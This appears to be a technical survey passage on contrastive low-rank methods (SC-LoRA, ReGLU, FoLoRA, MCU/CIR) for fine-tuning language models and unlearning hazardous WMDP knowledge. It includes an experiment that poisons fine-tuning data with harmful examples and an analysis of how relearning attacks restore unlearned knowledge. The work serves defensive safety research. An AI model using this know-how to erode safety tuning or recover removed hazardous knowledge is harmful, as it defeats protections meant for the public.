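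Energy is a better guide to a weight change's side effects than to its benefits. Kim and colleagues show that if the later parts of the network can amplify a change by at most a factor $L$, the change in the model's final output on the baseline is at most $L$ times the change at this layer. A weight change that leaves the baseline activations the same therefore leaves the output on those texts the same. High task energy means that the change could affect the task, but whether it helps depends on the output direction $u$ and its sign, which training has to find.

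### Subtraction for fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training two thin matrices for each layer and leaving the original weights fixed. The new weights are $W_0+BA$, where $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ maps these to the output. Standard LoRA starts with one matrix random and the other at zero. *SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses the contrast between two datasets to choose better starting values.

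They work with the layer's outputs $h=W_0x$. For a subspace $S$ of $r$ dimensions with projection matrix $P_S$, they define the reward

$$R(S)=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E_{\text{task}}\lVert P_Sh\rVert^2-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\lVert P_Sh\rVert^2 .$$

They prove that the best subspace is the span of the top $r$ eigenvectors of $(1-\beta)M^h_{\text{task}}-\beta M^h_{\text{base}}$, where $M^h$ is the second-moment matrix of the outputs. The proof rewrites each average as $\operatorname{tr}(P_SM^h)$ and uses the same trace argument as contrastive PCA. Dividing the matrix by $1-\beta$ gives contrastive PCA on uncentred matrices with $\alpha=\beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta=0.5$ means $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.9$ means $\alpha=9$.

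The method uses these eigenvectors as the columns of $Q$ and starts training from $B=Q$ and $A=Q^\top W_0$. It subtracts this initial $BA$ from the fixed weights so that the model's output is unchanged at first. At the start of training, the adapter therefore produces exactly the part of the output of $W_0$ that lies in $S$.

The theorem describes this starting point and not the change that training makes. For small updates $\delta B$ and $\delta A$, the output changes by approximately

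$$\delta B\,Q^\top h+Q\,\delta A\,x .$$

The first term is small on the baseline because baseline outputs have little energy in $S$. The second term stays within $S$, but nothing keeps it small on baseline inputs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not strongly constrain training, and that longer or harder fine-tuning could still erode what the model knew.

They estimated each matrix from 256 texts, after summing each text's output vectors over its tokens. The result differs from the matrix in the formula, because a weight change acts on each token separately. Summing misses some of the variation that averages out within a text. It also gives longer texts more weight: along a direction with a constant mean, a text twice as long counts four times as much.

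In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems, with trivia questions from the NQ-open dataset as the baseline. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Data used to choose the start | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 25.75 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 19.41 | 28.60 |
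| Standard LoRA | None | 18.30 | 23.62 |
| CorDA, task variant | Task | 15.15 | 29.87 |
| CorDA, preservation variant | Baseline | 21.39 | 25.79 |
| SC-LoRA, $\beta=0$ | Task | 18.88 | 31.25 |
| SC-LoRA, $\beta=0.5$ | Both | 21.17 | 31.00 |
| SC-LoRA, $\beta=0.8$ | Both | 22.73 | 30.04 |

The SC-LoRA rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the method is uncentred PCA of the task outputs. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 6.9 points to 3.0 and lowered the mathematics score by 1.2 points. Accuracy also rose from 44.3% to 50.5% on TriviaQA, which supplied no baseline texts, so the protection extended beyond NQ-open. CorDA, an earlier method, also uses one dataset at a time, but it decomposes the weights differently, so its rows are less direct evidence.

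A safety experiment gave a similar trade-off. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems after replacing 1% of them with harmful questions and answers. The baseline was 256 harmful questions paired with refusals. They then asked the model 330 other malicious questions. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating was 1.2% before fine-tuning and 23.9% after full fine-tuning. With SC-LoRA it was 10.9% at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.2% at $\beta=0.9$, while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark stayed at about 45%.

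CorDA's preservation variant also kept the share at 1.2%, so baseline data alone was enough to protect safety in this test. It reached only 40.3% on GSM8K, which suggests that the task data mainly helped the model learn the task. All these results come from one random seed, and Luo and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for a good balance, so small differences between methods mean little.

### The same subspace for unlearning

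Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, adapt the SC-LoRA theorem by making the texts to forget the task and the texts to retain the baseline. They look for a weight change that maximises

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\lVert\Delta Wx\rVert^2-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\lVert\Delta Wx\rVert^2 .$$

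Their theorem gives the same starting values, $B=Q$ and $A=Q^\top W_0$. Then $\Delta Wx=QQ^\top h$ is the projection of the output onto the subspace, and the rest of the proof is as before. The theorem is worded more broadly than the proof supports, because the proof compares only changes that project the layer's existing output onto a subspace of $r$ dimensions. Over all weight changes, the objective has no maximum, since doubling any $\Delta W$ with a positive score quadruples the score.

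The full method, ReGLU, adds a training penalty on overlap between the columns of $B$ and the leading principal directions of the retained texts' outputs. The penalty uses only one set of activations, so testing it separately shows how much the comparison adds.

They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with the model Zephyr-7B and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Lower accuracy means more forgetting, and guessing gives about 25%. The two columns use different unlearning losses:

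| Method | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Contrastive start only | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Retain-set penalty only | 40.4 | 45.0 |
| Both (ReGLU) | 35.1 | 41.4 |
| FILA | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| VILA | 38.1 | 51.0 |

The original model scored 54.6%, and every unlearned model kept at least 95% of its general ability. The contrastive start and the retain-set penalty worked about equally well alone, and better together. This supports using both sets of texts, but it doesn't show how much the subtraction itself contributes, because the contrastive start only sets the starting point, while the penalty acts throughout training. FILA and VILA rate individual parameters by their importance to each set of texts. ReGLU produced more forgetting than either method with both losses.

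Varying $\beta$ comes closer to isolating the effect of the subtraction. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy was 38.2% at $\beta=0.1$, which is nearly plain PCA of the forget set. It fell to 30.1% at the best value, 0.3, and rose to 42.6% at 0.7. TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, scores how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten biographies, with values nearer zero being better. That score hardly changed between $\beta=0.1$ (−2.2) and 0.3 (−2.1). Subtraction therefore helped on the cybersecurity questions but made almost no difference on TOFU.

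The best setting corresponds to $\alpha=0.43$, far below the 4 to 9 that worked well for SC-LoRA. This may be partly because Wikipedia text only loosely matches technical writing about viruses or malware. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* uses harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, and removes from the weight change the directions that the harmless questions span.

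### Division for fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues use the ratio of energies on the input side of the layer. They read the generalized eigenvalue $\rho$ as the gain on the task per unit of forgetting, where the baseline stands in for the model's pretraining data. Their method, FoLoRA, addresses the term that SC-LoRA leaves free. It starts $A$ in directions that baseline inputs do not reach, so early changes to $B$ have no effect on the baseline. It then controls the updates to $A$ throughout training:

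1. Rewrite $A$ in the coordinates of the generalized eigenvectors, scaled so that each one has a baseline energy of 1.
2. Compute the usual update in these coordinates with Adam, a standard optimiser.
3. Multiply the update along eigenvector $i$ by $\rho_i/(\rho_i+\lambda)$, or by a minimum value if that is larger.
4. Convert the result back to the original coordinates.

With the default settings, $\lambda=1$ and a minimum of 0.3, the multiplier slows the worst directions by a factor of about three but doesn't exclude any.

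The formula sums over tokens instead of averaging, so the multiplier also depends on how many tokens each matrix includes. The baseline texts contain at least 256,000 tokens, while the task matrix comes from 256 queries. If the queries average 100 tokens, a direction with the same average energy per token in both sets has $\rho\le0.1$ instead of 1 and gets the minimum multiplier.

Much of the protection may come from the first step, which scales the coordinates so that updates of equal length have equal effects on the baseline. This scaling needs only the baseline matrix. Raising the minimum multiplier weakens the role of $\rho$ but does not change the scaling. When Kim and colleagues raised it, performance on the new task improved modestly, while preservation first improved and then declined. Suppressing low-ratio directions therefore helped only when the suppression was not too strong.

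They argue that neither matrix alone gives suitable coordinates, since the eigenvectors of one do not diagonalise the other, but their experiments do not train in the coordinates of a single matrix. The nearest comparison is with LoRA-Null, which starts the adapter where the baseline has the least energy and ignores the task. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B after fine-tuning on mathematics, with preservation averaged over nine benchmarks:

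| Method | Baseline text | Preservation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 35.54 | – |
| Standard LoRA | – | 34.64 | 42.74 |
| CorDA | NQ-open | 32.58 | 42.64 |
| CorDA | Model-generated | 32.97 | 42.74 |
| LoRA-Null | NQ-open | 34.77 | 43.86 |
| LoRA-Null | Model-generated | 35.30 | 43.12 |
| FoLoRA | NQ-open | 36.28 | 44.28 |
| FoLoRA | Model-generated | 36.54 | 44.02 |

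FoLoRA did better than LoRA-Null on both measures with either baseline. The second matrix could be the reason, but so could the fact that FoLoRA adjusts every update, while LoRA-Null only sets the starting point.

The model-generated baseline consists of texts the larger Qwen3-4B wrote without a prompt. Kim and colleagues favour it because trivia questions cover only part of what a model learned. FoLoRA scored 0.26 points higher with this baseline than with NQ-open. The whole difference came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the two baselines were level on the other eight benchmarks. The reported percentages fit a 198-question version of GPQA, so the difference amounts to five questions.

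On Llama-2-7B, where results are averages over three seeds, FoLoRA also had the best scores for both preservation and the new task. After fine-tuning on code, it scored 25.6 on factual questions and 22.2 on code, compared with 23.2 and 20.8 for LoRA-Null. The factual score is slightly above the original model's 25.1 because accuracy on WebQS rose from 5.9% to 10.8%. Accuracy fell on the other two datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-open, so the model may still have forgotten some facts.

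### Can retraining undo the change?

A little further training may restore what a model has unlearned. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that this happens because unlearning mostly changes the directions of highest variance, which retraining restores fastest. Zeguan Xiao is also the first author of the work on ReGLU.

The second-moment matrix explains why. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights by $D$, and retraining minimises $\tfrac12\mathbb E\lVert Dx\rVert^2$, a simplified loss that is zero once the old outputs return. Its gradient is $DM$, so each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $D$ by $I-\eta M$. Along an eigenvector of $M$ with energy $m$, the fraction of the change that survives $T$ steps is

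$$(1-\eta m)^T\approx e^{-\eta mT}.$$

In the three-direction example with $\eta=0.005$, ten retraining steps leave 0.1% of a weight change along the formatting direction, 60% along the task signal and 99.8% along the nearly silent direction. High energy along a direction means that a small weight change there has a large effect, but also that retraining reverses it quickly.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues derived similar exponential laws under linear approximations. They measured recovery in Llama-3.1-8B by applying PCA to activations on the forgotten texts. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the leading components, but much less along minor ones. The pattern also appeared with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64.

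Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and the top principal components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes common directions from both the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs before updating the weights. To test the result, they retrained each unlearned model on 80% of the forgotten material and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%:

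| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking (the basic unlearning loss) | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| With MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

MCU alone did little to prevent recovery, and most of the improvement came from CIR. This fits the argument above, because CIR restricts which input directions a weight change can respond to. MCU acts on the loss, so the optimiser can still make weight changes that respond to high-energy inputs.

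Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy further on all three datasets. The choice of components also mattered, since removing 32 middle or random directions instead of the top ones left cybersecurity accuracy at about 37%. However, these tests are small. The biology set has 144 questions, so the held-out fifth has about 29, and the further drop of 3.3 points there amounts to roughly one question. Similar results in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B make chance a less likely explanation.

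This is a problem for methods that choose unlearning directions by subtraction. A direction's contrastive score cannot exceed its task energy, so the top directions have a lot of energy on the forget set. Retraining on similar texts should therefore quickly reverse weight changes that read from them. ReGLU chooses directions on the output side, so the simple formula does not apply to it directly, but its subspace favours the high-energy outputs where Xiao, Xu and colleagues saw the most recovery. The main results for ReGLU measure forgetting before any retraining.

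The baseline is still necessary, because a direction with low energy on the forget set can have high energy on the texts to retain. The ratio may suit lasting changes better than the difference, since it can favour directions with low energy on both sets. But unlearning also changes the weights slowly along such directions, for the same reason that retraining does. To reach the same level of forgetting, CIR with MCU needed 208 steps on the cybersecurity questions and 231 on biology, compared with 96 and 154 for CIR alone.
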